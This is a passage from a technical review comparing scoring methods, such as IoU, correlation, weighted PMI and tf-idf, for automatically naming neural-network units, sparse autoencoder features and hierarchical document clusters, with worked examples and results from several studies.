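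Random damage is artificial, since real labels go wrong in systematic ways. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test on the ImageNet classes using real broader categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. Recall again fell for no units, while IoU fell for 99.8% of them and correlation fell for 99.6%.

### Units that are rarely active

Several common scores fail these tests only when the unit is rarely active. For example, if a unit is active on 100 of a million inputs, and a label applies to those 100 and another 100, the label is wrong half the time it applies, so its IoU is 0.5. Its accuracy is still 99.99%, because it is wrong on only 100 of the million inputs.

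The next table shows how much each score fell in Oikarinen and colleagues' simulations when a perfect label was made twice as broad. AUC is the chance that the label applies more strongly to a random active input than to a random inactive one, with ties counting as half. The "top and random" version of correlation uses a sample in which half the inputs are those that activate the unit most strongly and half are random.

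| Score | Active on 10% of inputs | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 0.167 | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.146 |
| Accuracy | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| AUC | 0.084 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Correlation, top and random | 0.029 | 0.003 | 0.0002 | 0.0000 |

IoU does not change with rarity because it ignores inputs where the unit is inactive and the label does not apply. These inputs raise accuracy and AUC, and rarer units have more of them. Sparse features, which may be active on fewer than 0.01% of contexts, are at the far right of the table or beyond it.

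Oikarinen and colleagues found the same pattern in sets of real units. When the labels became too broad, balanced accuracy fell for all of the units in a dataset of bird photographs, where every property, such as a wing colour, appears in at least 5% of the images. It fell for only 24% of the units from an ImageNet classifier, where each class makes up 0.1% of the images.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of active inputs and the share of inactive inputs that a label gets right. Detection scoring with equal numbers of active and random inactive texts estimates the same quantity, so it has the same weakness with rare features. The early work on GPT-2's neurons used top-and-random sampling, which also has this weakness. Correlation passes both tests on a uniform sample but fails the extra-labels test on a top-and-random sample. Researchers can oversample strongly activating examples to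 save money if they correct the score for the sampling.

Methods that generate test inputs from a label have the opposite bias. Kopf and colleagues use a text-to-image model to generate pictures from the label, then compare the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. For the output neurons of one ImageNet classifier, generated pictures of the correct class produced higher activations than the photographs 98% of the time, compared with 47% for pictures of a random class. The separation is clear, but a random label is easy to reject. Like tests on texts written from a label, this method cannot detect what the label leaves out. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, the two measures it uses fell for only 53% and 60% of units when half the labels were missing.

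### Ranking labels on units with known names

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement. To see how well the scores find correct labels, Oikarinen and colleagues put together ten sets of units with known names and scored every unit against every candidate label. They then measured how consistently correct pairs ranked above incorrect ones, with a result of 1 if all correct pairs come first and close to 0 for random scores. They tuned adjustable values, including λ, on 5% of the units in each set and tested on the rest.

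| Score | Average of ten sets | ImageNet, single classes | ImageNet with 400 broader categories | GPT-2 XL, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.877 | 1.000 | 0.940 | 0.999 |
| IoU | 0.814 | 0.999 | 0.876 | 0.988 |
| Precision | 0.804 | 0.999 | 0.859 | 0.978 |
| Weighted PMI | 0.800 | 0.999 | 0.757 | 0.996 |
| Recall | 0.672 | 0.999 | 0.083 | 0.995 |

Frequency weighting (recall) has the lowest average score. With single ImageNet classes, all five scores are almost perfect and the weighting makes no difference. When the set also includes broader categories, recall drops from 0.999 to 0.083 because it cannot rank a class above a category that contains that class. This set accounts for about 59% of the average gap between recall and precision.

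On the tokens of GPT-2 XL, recall beat precision. The candidates were the 500 most common tokens, and no token is a broader version of another, so the main weakness of frequency weighting had no effect. *CLIP-Dissect* compared the accuracy of similarity functions using a list of single classes, so its results provide little evidence about how those functions handle broad and narrow labels.

The collapse is also much smaller with imperfect annotations. When a model similar to CLIP judged which labels applied to each image, recall scored 0.58 and precision 0.64 on the set with broader categories. Those conditions are closer to ordinary practice, since few datasets have exact labels for every candidate.

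Correlation did best, with an average rank of 1.6 among the 17 scores. Oikarinen and colleagues think continuous scores do better because a yes-or-no cut-off discards information about how strongly the unit responds, and no single cut-off suits every unit. The gap between correlation and IoU was largest for neurons trained to detect properties of birds, where correlation scored 0.89 and IoU 0.64.

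Correlation also has a simple connection to the dial between frequency and specificity. If activity and presence are both yes-or-no and both rare, then

$$\mathrm{correlation} \approx \sqrt{\mathrm{recall}\times\mathrm{precision}}$$

Taking logarithms gives each half the weight, which is the same as weighted PMI at λ = 0.5. For the legal feature, the exact correlations are 0.44 for "judge", 0.34 for "court", 0.17 for "estoppel" and 0.02 for "the". Weighted PMI at λ = 0.5 ranks the words in the same order.

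Cosine similarity came second, with 0.867, although it had done very badly in *CLIP-Dissect*. Unlike correlation, which subtracts the average first, cosine similarity depends on the average level of the two lists. When Oikarinen and colleagues added 1 to every activation of some well-understood neurons, its ranking score fell almost to zero, while the other scores stayed the same. CLIP's raw scores may have caused a similar problem in *CLIP-Dissect*. Oikarinen and Weng's own explanation was that cosine similarity gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron.

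Most of the ten sets consist of output neurons, and Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden neurons could differ systematically. They are more confident about the missing-labels and extra-labels tests, because the effect of rare activity follows from the formulas and doesn't depend on unit type.

### The words people choose

A label can predict a unit's activity and still not be the one a person would choose. In *Without the Clutter of Unimportant Words*, Chuang, Heer and Manning studied which keywords people choose for ordinary texts. They asked 69 graduate students to describe doctoral thesis abstracts, singly or in groups of three, with at least five keywords or phrases for each abstract or group. The students gave 5,611 responses to 144 abstracts from six departments, including history and mechanical engineering.

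The researchers measured how common a phrase is by dividing the logarithm of its number of occurrences on the web by the logarithm of the number for "the". If "the" occurred ten billion times, a phrase with a commonness of 0.5 would occur 100,000 times. The students most often chose phrases in the middle of this scale, and chose fewer toward either end. They chose more common terms and fewer long phrases when they described three abstracts together, or three on different subjects. Whether they knew the field made little difference.

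Chuang and colleagues then fitted a model to predict which phrases in an abstract the students would choose. Students were more likely to choose a phrase the more often it occurred in the abstract, and much less likely to choose one that is very common in English. With everything else equal, a phrase between 20% and 40% on the commonness scale had about 8.5 times the odds of one above 80%. But the students showed no preference for the rarest phrases, and those below 20% had slightly lower odds than those between 20% and 40%.

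This differs from idf, which keeps adding weight as a word gets rarer. Once the model included commonness on the web, a higher tf-idf score slightly lowered a phrase's predicted chances. Simply combining frequency in the text with commonness on the web worked as well as Dunning's likelihood-ratio statistic, which was among the best of the seven scores compared. Tf-idf did worse than the likelihood-ratio statistic on single words and worse than a plain count on longer phrases, because many four- and five-word phrases occur only once and tie.

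Of the chosen phrases that occurred in the abstract, 82% belonged to a technical term (a noun with any adjectives or nouns attached to it), compared with only 8% of all phrases in the abstracts. Adding this grammatical information improved the predictions more than switching between the best frequency scores did. About a third of the responses did not occur in the text, so no weighting of the text's words could have produced them.

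In a later test, paid raters compared word clouds for 24 short texts. They preferred the cloud from a simplified version of the model in 267 ratings and the cloud from the likelihood-ratio statistic in 208, with 101 ties. The model's cloud included phrases while the likelihood-ratio cloud had only single words, so some of the preference may be due to the phrases rather than the weighting.

Summarising a text also differs from naming a feature. The students did not have to distinguish one abstract from 9,000 others, and they read text written to make a point, whereas a unit's evidence is a set of unrelated snippets. The study is therefore much stronger evidence about which labels people find natural than about which labels help them find the right unit.

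### Why the best λ differs between experiments

The experiments used λ values from 0.2 to 1, but these values aren't comparable across methods. MILAN scores whole sentences, and a high λ removes the grammar that makes them readable. CLIP-Dissect avoids this problem because it scores words from a list. It also penalizes a word for fitting other neurons in the layer well, regardless of how common the word is in English. Its use of λ = 1 therefore doesn't justify using ordinary PMI on word counts, where a typo that occurs once can rank first.

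How much weight to give frequency depends on the candidate labels. Recall was as good as any other score when no label could contain another, but almost useless when exact annotations made broad and narrow labels compete. Full specificity has done well only in CLIP-Dissect's soft version, which requires a word to fit up to 100 images and had one neuron per class to name. Precision alone cannot detect that a label covers only half of what it should. Scores that penalize labels for being either too broad or too narrow avoid these failures, and correlation and IoU do so without a λ to tune.

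A researcher who tunes λ on output neurons should first add broader and narrower terms to the list of candidates. Otherwise λ may end up close to zero, as it probably did for the GPT-2 tokens, and would then do almost nothing to prevent broad labels on hidden units. Even a carefully chosen λ may not work for hidden units if many of them share a concept, because output neurons don't test how well the method labels units that overlap.

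## How the size of the unit changes which weighting works

Every score so far depends on counts, which change with what is treated as one item (a token, a passage or a whole cluster) and which items form the background. The formulas leave both choices open. As a result, a weighting that works for a cluster of a thousand documents can fail for a feature with five active examples.

### Tokens, passages and whole clusters

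Suppose a feature is active on 20 passages of 50 words each, out of a collection of 1,000 passages. "Verdict" occurs once in each of 12 of those 20 passages. "Smith" occurs ten times in each of two of them, both about the same trial. In the whole collection, "verdict" occurs 30 times in 30 passages and "Smith" 40 times in 20 passages.

| What counts as one item | Frequency of "verdict" | Frequency of "Smith" | PMI of "verdict" | PMI of "Smith" |
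|---|---|---|---|---|
| A passage | 60% | 10% | 4.32 | 2.32 |
| A word | 1.2% | 2.0% | 4.32 | 4.64 |

"Verdict" scores higher than "Smith" under both weightings if the program counts passages, and lower under both if it counts words, so the choice of item matters more here than the choice between frequency and specificity. If the program joins the 20 passages into one item and only records which words are present, the two words tie.

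Counting tokens causes another problem for neurons and sparse features. A feature might be active only on "of" in the phrase "court of appeal". A token-by-token record would never pair that feature with "court", but a passage-by-passage record would pair them every time the phrase activated the feature.

Passage length matters too. A word that makes up 0.1% of a text, spread at random, will occur in about 3% of 32-word passages and 23% of 256-word passages. Its idf falls from 5.0 to 2.1, and a stop list with a 10% cut-off would delete it only from the longer passages.

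### Idf with only a few clusters

If each cluster counts as one item, idf can take only as many values as there are clusters. With three clusters, a word gets log 3 (1.10 in natural logarithms) if it occurs in one cluster, log 1.5 (0.41) if it occurs in two, and 0 if it occurs in all three. A single occurrence in each of the other clusters therefore reduces a word's score to zero, however often it occurs in the cluster being labelled.

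Suppose clusters about law, medicine and sport contain 10,000 words each. The last two columns show the scores for the law cluster.

| Word | Times in law | Times in medicine | Times in sport | Ordinary tf-idf | Class-based tf-idf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 600 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 1,128 |
| court | 100 | 1 | 40 | 0 | 428 |
| plaintiff | 30 | 0 | 1 | 12.2 | 173 |
| estoppel | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.3 | 24 |

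Ordinary tf-idf ranks "estoppel" above "court" because "court" also appears in one medical text about a court case and in some texts about tennis. Class-based tf-idf avoids this because it uses each word's total count, which one extra occurrence hardly changes.

But "the" now ranks first. Its weight in this example is 1.88, but it would be 0.15 with 100 clusters of the same size. With only three clusters, the total count of "the" is well below the length of an average cluster, so the penalty for common words nearly disappears. Grootendorst removed stop words from two of the three collections in the main comparison, which hides the problem. BERTopic lets users reduce the number of topics by repeatedly merging the least common topic with the one most similar to it. If the program then recalculates the weights, common words will rank higher in the labels.

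Another solution is to calculate idf from passages or documents, even when the unit being labeled is a cluster. A collection with three clusters may still contain thousands of documents, enough for idf to separate "court" from "the".

### Units with a handful of active examples

A rarely active feature has the opposite problem, because one snippet is a large share of its evidence. Suppose a word occurs in 20% of the inputs that activate a feature and 3% of the background. In a random sample of five active snippets, the word has a 33% chance of not occurring, which would make its PMI minus infinity. If it occurs once, its PMI is 2.7 bits, and if it occurs twice, 3.7 bits. With 100 active snippets, its PMI would usually be between 2.4 and 3.0 bits.

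Small samples also limit how much specificity a score can safely use. Suppose "bail" occurs in 80% of a feature's active snippets and 1% of all snippets. An unrelated word happens to occur in one active snippet. If $n$ is the number of active snippets and $q$ is the unrelated word's share of all snippets, weighted PMI prefers the unrelated word when

$$\lambda > \frac{\log(0.8\,n)}{\log(0.01/q)}$$

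| Active snippets | Unrelated word in 10 of 10,000 snippets | Unrelated word in 1 of 10,000 snippets |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | wins above λ = 0.60 | wins above λ = 0.30 |
| 20 | never wins | wins above λ = 0.60 |
| 100 | never wins | wins above λ = 0.95 |

Here, λ = 0.5 is safe for a feature with 20 examples, but with five examples it may produce a label that occurs only once in the whole collection. Another sample of five snippets would contain different unrelated words, so the label would change even though the feature had not. If a stop list had removed the function words, plain frequency would still rank "bail" above the rare word, because "bail" appears in four snippets and the rare word in one.

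A similar problem arises when BERTopic shows how a topic changes over time, because splitting the topic's documents by date leaves fewer documents for each label. As a partial remedy, BERTopic takes the rarity weights from the whole collection and can average each period's scores with those of the previous period. Grootendorst makes the averaging optional because topics don't always change gradually. A labelling program could similarly average a rare feature's scores with those of features whose directions are close, but this would make neighbouring features more likely to share a label.

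### Choosing the background for a child cluster

Hierarchies make the choice of background harder because every item in a child cluster also belongs to its parent. Suppose a collection of 10,000 snippets has a parent cluster of 400 about courts, divided equally among four children, one of which is about bail. "Court" occurs in 60 of the bail cluster's 100 snippets, 240 of the parent's and 500 of the whole collection's. "Bail" occurs in 50, 55 and 60 snippets respectively. The next table gives the logarithm of each word's share in the bail cluster divided by its share in the background.

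| Background for the child cluster | court | bail |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 snippets | 3.58 | 6.38 |
| The parent's 400 snippets | 0 | 1.86 |
| The parent's other 300 snippets | 0 | 4.91 |

"Court" looks distinctive compared with the whole collection, so it could end up in the labels of all four children, even though it adds nothing new relative to the parent. But the parent is a poor background for scoring words because the child makes up a quarter of it. This limits any word's score to 2 bits, and the limit would be 0.15 bits if the child made up 90% of the parent.

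The 2018 comparison by Moura and colleagues includes two methods from Muhr and colleagues (2010). The first multiplies a term's count by two idf weights, a global one calculated from the whole collection and a local one calculated from the parent cluster's documents. The global weight lowers the scores of words that are common throughout the collection, and the local weight lowers the scores of words that the child's siblings share. The second method uses the parent's documents, excluding the child's, as the background, as in the last row of the table.

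Neither solution gives the parent a name that distinguishes it from its children. Comparing the parent with a child doesn't help, because every snippet in the child is also in the parent.

### Sorting words by level

Glover, Pennock and colleagues (2002), in *Inferring Hierarchical Descriptions*, use frequency and rarity to decide which level of the hierarchy a word describes. A word that is common in the cluster and rare in the collection, such as "biology" for a set of biology pages, should name the cluster. A word that is common in the cluster but also fairly common in the collection, such as "science", should name the cluster's parent. A word that occurs in only part of the cluster and is very rare elsewhere, such as "genetics", should name a child.

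They tested this on 41 categories from the Open Directory, a hand-made directory of websites. Many pages did not contain the name of their own category. "Multimedia", for example, occurred in only 13% of the multimedia pages. It occurred in 42% of descriptions made from the words around links to those pages, so Glover and colleagues used such descriptions in their final test. Their program then applied these cut-offs:

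- **Parent:** the word occurs in 6% to 8% of the background.
- **Cluster:** it occurs in at most 6% of the background and more than 40% of the cluster.
- **Child:** it occurs in under 2% of the background and under 40% of the cluster.

The program ranked the correct parent among its top five parent terms in all 41 categories. In about 80% of categories, its top name for the cluster was the directory's name or a close equivalent. However, the categories had only three different parents ("science", "computers" and "sports"), and all 41 were at a similar depth in the directory. Glover and colleagues also set the cut-offs by hand from the same data, and changed "computers" to "computer" after looking at it. They expect the cut-offs to change with how general the topic is. For example, a cluster about gene sequencing might have "DNA" as its parent, which is a much rarer word than "science".

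For the legal feature with 100 active snippets, these cut-offs would make "court" its name and "estoppel" the name of a child, so words that competed in earlier examples would now describe different levels. "The" is too common for any level. "Judge" is exactly on the 40% line, so it gets no level, but one more active snippet containing it would make it a name for the feature, and one fewer would make it a name for a child.

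A method by Popescul and Ungar (2000) needs no hand-set cut-offs on frequency. Starting at the top of the hierarchy, it tests whether each term is spread over a cluster's children in proportion to their size. If a child has $n_j$ of the parent's $n$ words and the term occurs $f$ times in the parent, the expected count in that child is

$$E_j = f \times \frac{n_j}{n}$$

The test squares each difference between the real and expected counts and divides it by the expected count. It does this for the term and for all other words, then adds up the results. If the total is small enough to be due to chance, the program makes the term a label for the parent and removes it from the children. Otherwise, it removes the term from the parent and leaves it for the children.

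Suppose "court" occurs 60, 66, 55 and 59 times in four child clusters of equal size. The expected count in each is 60, and the chi-squared statistic is about 1, well below the 7.8 needed for significance at the 5% level, so "court" becomes a label for the parent. If "bail" occurs 50, 2, 2 and 1 times, it clearly belongs to the first child, but the test excludes it because it requires at least five occurrences in each child. The words most closely tied to one child are the most likely to fail this requirement.

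A very large cluster causes a different error. With ten times as much text and the same proportions, the total for "court" would be about 10.5, which is significant. The program would then move "court" down to the children because of differences too small to matter to a reader.

Moura, Marcacini and Rezende, in *Easily Labelling Hierarchical Document Clusters*, address the problem of small counts. In Popescul and Ungar's method, an undecided term stays in the lists for both parent and children, which makes labels repeat. The new method tests only the children that contain the term, and if only one does, the term goes to that child. They compared the two methods on 47 papers about artificial intelligence and 51 about computational linguistics. When used as search queries, the new labels produced a measurable score for 65% and 74% of the clusters, compared with 11% and 24% for the original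 labels. But a document had to contain every term in the query, which favours the new method's shorter lists. Specialists graded the original labels slightly higher on both collections, though the differences were not significant. Some thought the repeated words gave a broader interpretation.

In *Automatically labeling hierarchical clusters* (2006), Treeratpituk and Callan score each candidate label using the cluster, its parent and the whole collection, so a label can depend on both a local and a general background. Their method builds on Glover and colleagues' model and weights a descriptive score by tf-idf. Its cut-offs must again be found by experiment.

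### Sixteen methods on five collections

The 2018 comparison tested many of these ideas together. Its main test of hierarchy used search queries that required at least one label term from the cluster and at least one from each cluster above it. The next table gives the average F score for four of the sixteen methods. The manufacturing articles were in Portuguese.

| Method | Chemistry | Computer science | Physics | Manufacturing | Cancer abstracts |
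|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent terms | 0.098 | 0.111 | 0.102 | 0.081 | 0.0013 |
| Frequency × global and local idf | 0.090 | 0.116 | 0.114 | 0.084 | 0.0022 |
| Chi-squared against the rest of the parent | 0.139 | 0.105 | 0.129 | 0.288 | 0.0004 |
| Popescul and Ungar's test | 0.063 | 0.090 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.0024 |

Comparison with the rest of the parent did much better than frequency on three of the four small collections but much worse on the cancer abstracts, where Popescul and Ungar's test came first among all sixteen methods. Moura and colleagues conclude that a large collection needs a background wider than the parent. Size may not be the whole explanation, because the cancer collection also contained abstracts instead of full articles and was clustered with a different algorithm. The formula for comparison with the rest of the parent may also contain an error. As printed,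 it subtracts the cluster's own count twice, which would distort the scores if the program did the same.

The averages also reflect tiny clusters more than they first appear to. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests imply about two clusters per document, as in a tree that keeps branching until each document stands alone. If the clusters came from such a tree, about half of them were single documents, which would help explain the very low scores. Every candidate term in the cancer collection occurred in at least 660 abstracts, so a query made only from a single abstract's own label would return at least 660 abstracts when only one was relevant. Its F score could not exceed 0.003 under any weighting.

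Comparing a cluster with the rest of its parent worked poorly near the bottom of the small hierarchies, where clusters are smallest. Weighting by frequency worked well for individual clusters but less well for showing how the levels were related.

Different methods did best on the Wikipedia coherence scores. On the cancer abstracts, the top quarter of labels scored at least 0.12 for methods that gave extra weight to terms spread through a cluster's descendants. The cutoff for the top quarter was slightly lower for plain frequency, and only 0.07 for comparing a cluster with the rest of its parent. The words that best separated a cluster from its siblings were less likely to form a coherent list.

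### When a wider dictionary splits a feature

Sparse features can form similar hierarchies. A small dictionary might have one feature for all text about courts, while a larger dictionary has separate features for bail, sentencing and appeals. Researchers call this feature splitting. Suppose the broad feature is active on the parent's 400 snippets from the earlier example, and the bail feature is active on the 100 about bail.

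| Score | Broad feature: court | Broad feature: bail | Narrow feature: court | Narrow feature: bail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| PMI | 3.58 | 4.52 | 3.58 | 6.38 |
| Weighted PMI, λ = 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.83 | 1.42 | 2.69 |
| IoU | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.45 |

Choosing labels by frequency gives both features the label "court", which fits only the broad one. PMI gives both the label "bail", which fits only the narrow one. Weighted PMI at λ = 0.5 and IoU label each feature correctly because they penalise both misses and false alarms.

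Real dictionaries don't always follow this example, in which the broad feature divides into narrower ones. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which convert each text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the feature directions in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary, so most of these features seem to persist as the dictionary grows. The larger dictionaries had about as many broad features as the smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones. K-means clusters, by contrast, all became smaller as their number increased.

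This difference affects how researchers should choose λ. One setting may be enough for clusters of similar size. But a wide dictionary contains both very broad and very narrow features, so a setting tuned on one kind may give poor names to the other. Peng and colleagues found 114,762 parent-child pairs within one dictionary of 131,072 features. One chain runs from music to jazz to John Coltrane, and another from food to potatoes to hash browns.

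Some broad features have no single subject. One feature in a 4,096-feature dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and questions about the Transformers film characters. The largest dictionary had separate features for several of these meanings. "Transform" reasonably describes what much of the broad feature's text has in common, while a distinctive word such as "Autobots" would describe only one part of it. Labelling each group of examples separately, as NeuronScope does for neurons, would give a reader more information than either word.

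Applying the document methods to these features is an inference. Glover and colleagues tested their cut-offs on descriptions of web pages, and the 2018 comparison used document clusters. Peng and colleagues tested which features persist and split, but not which weighting produces the best labels for them. The inference is reasonable where a parent feature is active whenever its child is, because every text that activates the child then also activates the parent, just as every document in a child cluster also belongs to the parent cluster.

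Splitting can break that condition. In the smallest dictionary for one of the embedding models, a feature for the prefix "a" was active on 96% of inputs with the prefix "ab", 88% of those with "ap" and 99% of those with "as". In a dictionary of 2,048 features, the corresponding feature was active on only 24%, 34% and 39%, and separate features covered most of the inputs with each longer prefix. If every input that still activates the broad feature begins with "a", the label "begins with 'a'" keeps a perfect frequency score but loses precision.

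Recovery of the "a" prefix improved again in much larger dictionaries. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many active features per text as the largest ones. The label a feature needs may therefore change with the limit on active features, even if the dictionary's size stays the same. Where such a gap remains, an accurate label would be something like "begins with 'a', but usually not 'ab', 'ap' or 'as'", which no weighting can produce from a list of single terms.

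## Naming groups of texts by the features they share

Once a dictionary's features have labels, researchers can use those labels as candidate terms for describing a document, a dataset or a cluster of a model's outputs. To describe a document, a program runs it through the model, records which features are active, and uses their labels.

Features have an advantage over words here because one feature can cover several words. Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, give the example of a question about when the "womb" rises during pregnancy. A search engine that matched words missed the passage with the answer, which uses "uterus". The question and the passage both activate a feature labelled "Uterine anatomy and health significance". A feature can also supply a term that appears nowhere in the text, such as "typos" for a page full of misspellings.

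The same four counts apply with the roles changed, so $N_{11}$ is now the number of documents in the group that activate a given feature. The dispute over weighting arises here too, because some features are active on almost every text. A program that describes a group by its most frequent features will pick them, just as ranking words by raw count picks "the".

### Frequent features in dense retrieval

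A dense retrieval system converts passages and queries into embeddings and returns the passages whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Park, Kim and Ko trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on the embeddings of about 8.8 million web passages, with about 32 features active per passage. A language model then labelled each feature in at most eight words.

Some features were active far more often than others. Park and colleagues report that the most frequent ones were abstract and harder to interpret, while the rare ones were specific. They therefore multiplied each activation by the feature's idf. The next table shows the effect on five features of a passage about wages and prices in the 1960s. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming natural logarithms.

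| Feature label | Activation | Activation × idf | Share of passages that activate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and concept distinctions in text | 4.943 | 0.00 | nearly all |
| Historical financial and social benchmarks circa 1960 | 0.903 | 5.801 | 0.16% |
| Fact-based encyclopedic descriptive prose | 0.555 | 0.981 | 17% |
| 1960s–70s cultural and fashion evolution | 0.296 | 1.583 | 0.5% |
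| Income-related financial and economic concepts | 0.256 | 1.623 | 0.2% |

Idf removes the feature for definitions, which is otherwise more than five times as strong as any other in the table, and puts the feature for 1960s benchmarks first. A stop list that removed only the definitions feature would also have put the benchmarks feature first. The gradual weight makes a difference lower in the ranking, where it moves "encyclopedic prose" below the two features about incomes and culture.

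To test whether the labels are informative, Park and colleagues gave six graduate students the labels and idf-weighted activations for a passage and asked them to pick that passage from a set of ten. The students were right in 94.3% of 600 trials, compared with 10% for guessing. However, the nine wrong passages were chosen at random, so most were probably about other subjects, and a broad label would often have been enough to identify the right one. Nobody did the task with unweighted activations, so the result supports the claim that the labels are informative but doesn't show whether the weighting helped.

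Evidence about the weighting comes from search, where Park and colleagues used the features in a version of BM25, a standard formula that combines idf with adjustments for repeated terms and long documents. They measured mean reciprocal rank, which gives a query 1 point if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The score was 0.343 with the full formula and 0.274 with raw activations. With a dictionary that has 128 active features per passage, the scores were 0.368 and 0.316. The raw version seems to omit the other adjustments as well as idf, so idf may not account for the whole difference.

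*Latent Terms* (2026) also treats the features of dense retrievers as a vocabulary ready for BM25. It describes this vocabulary as Zipfian, meaning that a few terms are very common and most are rare, as in ordinary language.

### SAE-IDF

The most detailed test of idf on features concerns matching. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, try to find the same item in two systems that describe it differently. One database of general knowledge has a class called "trainstation", for example, and another has "RailwayStation". They call each item a symbol and their method SAE-IDF. It has four steps:

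1. A language model reads the symbol in contexts taken from its own system, such as the names of particular stations.
2. A sparse autoencoder converts the model's activations at the symbol's tokens into feature activations. The program averages these over tokens and contexts. The result, $a(s)$, is the symbol's sparse code, a list of 131,072 numbers that are mostly zero.
3. The program multiplies each number by the feature's idf.
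4. It compares the weighted codes by cosine similarity and chooses the candidate most similar to the query.

The idf of feature $f$ is

$$\mathrm{idf}_f = \max\left(0,\ \log\frac{N}{1+\mathrm{df}(f)}\right)$$

$N$ is the number of symbols in a reference collection, and $\mathrm{df}(f)$ is the number of those symbols that activate the feature $f$. The maximum is needed only when a feature is active on every symbol, because the logarithm is then slightly negative.

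An invented collection of 1,000 texts shows why the weighting matters for cosine similarity. Of its four features, "formal prose" is active on 999 texts, "court proceedings" on 99, and "bail" and "recipes" on 9 each. Their idf values are 0, 2.3, 4.6 and 4.6.

| Text | Formal prose | Court proceedings | Bail | Recipes | Similarity to query | With idf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query, about a bail hearing | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | | |
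| Another bail hearing | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.980 | 1 |
| A recipe | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.985 | 0 |

Without idf, the recipe is the better match because its style is equally formal. With idf, it has nothing in common with the query.

Yang and colleagues tested SAE-IDF on 12 tasks with six kinds of material: formal mathematics, computer code, table columns, general databases, terms in different languages, and biomedical terms. They mainly compared it with the "dense" method, which averages the language model's activations without a sparse autoencoder. SAE-IDF did better on all 12 tasks with Google's Gemma 2 9B and on 11 with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

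To find out which component mattered, they removed the idf weights in one version and replaced the learned dictionary with a random one in another. The random dictionary had the same number of features and almost the same average number of active features per token. The next table gives mean reciprocal ranks for Gemma on two tasks in which the program is given a mathematical statement in Lean 4 and must find the same statement in another formal language.

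| Method | Lean 4 to Metamath | Lean 4 to HOL Light |
|---|---|---|
| Dense activations | 0.210 | 0.539 |
| Learned features, no idf | 0.095 | 0.493 |
| Random features, with idf | 0.146 | 0.349 |
| Learned features, with idf (SAE-IDF) | 0.661 | 0.898 |
| Best method that compares the text itself | 0.615 | 0.741 |

Features and idf each do worse alone than dense activations, but together they do much better. Features alone therefore don't solve the problem of common terms. They put what all the texts share into a few separate numbers, which idf can then give less weight. Yang and colleagues also tried an equivalent of idf on the dense activations, where each number mixes many concepts, but it scored only 0.251 on Metamath.

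Their breakdown of correct matches shows the same thing. Cosine similarity is a sum over features, so one can calculate each feature's contribution. One feature, active on 99% of the tokens in the Pile, was among the five largest contributors in 99% of correct matches without idf and in none with it. Features active on more than 1% of Pile tokens supplied 56% to 91% of the similarity without idf, depending on the task, and at most 6% with it. In one case, the correct match for the Chinese term for "fee" was "fee for conference", which ranked 40th without idf and first with it. With idf, a feature for fees and payments supplied 88% of the similarity.

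The last row of the table limits how far these results favour features over words. On Metamath, the best text method was ordinary tf-idf on words, which used no language model and scored only 0.046 less than SAE-IDF. On computer code, tf-idf scored slightly higher than SAE-IDF, at 0.468 against 0.464. The programs were in seven languages but kept the same variable names, so exact words were good evidence. A feature that treats similar words alike may lose some of that evidence.

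The harm from leaving out idf also varies by model. With Llama, learned features without idf scored 0.675 on Metamath, slightly above dense activations at 0.646, and idf raised the score to 0.787. This gain is considerable but much smaller than the sevenfold improvement with Gemma.

### Rare compared with what?

A feature's idf, like a word's, depends on the background collection. Yang and colleagues usually calculated it from the symbols they were matching. They also tried other weights on the same sparse codes, including an idf calculated from the Pile and the logarithm of the ratio of a feature's rate in the symbol to its background rate, which is close to PMI.

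| Weight on each feature | Lean 4 to Metamath | Lean 4 to HOL Light | Chinese to English terms | Computer code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.095 | 0.493 | 0.404 | 0.449 |
| idf from the symbols being matched | 0.661 | 0.898 | 0.754 | 0.464 |
| idf from the Pile | 0.190 | 0.588 | 0.710 | 0.451 |
| Log ratio of rates | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.726 | 0.438 |
| Log-odds | 0.190 | 0.277 | 0.509 | 0.471 |

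For the Chinese terms, weighting features by their rarity in general text works nearly as well as weighting them by their rarity among the symbols, but it fails for mathematics. A feature for the notation of formal proofs is rare on the web but active on nearly every theorem, so an idf computed from the Pile gives a high weight to a feature that nearly all the candidates share.

The reference collection can exclude the candidates. When Yang and colleagues calculated idf from 3,000 other theorems in each target language, the score fell to 0.588 on Metamath and rose slightly to 0.906 on HOL Light. To name clusters of chatbot answers, a researcher should therefore calculate idf from other chatbot answers, not from web text.

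### Comparing datasets and model outputs

Matching treats one text at a time. Jiang and colleagues, whose "reader" model records the features active in each document, also use the records to describe how one dataset differs from others. For each feature, they calculate

$$\mathrm{diff}(f) = p(f\mid \text{target}) - \max_j\, p(f\mid j)$$

Here $p(f\mid\text{target})$ is the share of the target dataset's documents that activate the feature, and $p(f\mid j)$ is the share in comparison dataset $j$. Taking the maximum is strict, because a feature that is common in one chatbot's answers scores close to zero if it is almost as common in the answers of a single other chatbot, even if eight more chatbots never show it.

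The score combines frequency and specificity without a λ. If $p$ is the target's share and $r$ is the highest rival share, the score is $p(1 - r/p)$, which is the feature's frequency reduced by the fraction that the rival matches. The features in the next table are invented.

| Feature | Target | Highest rival | Difference | Log ratio (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
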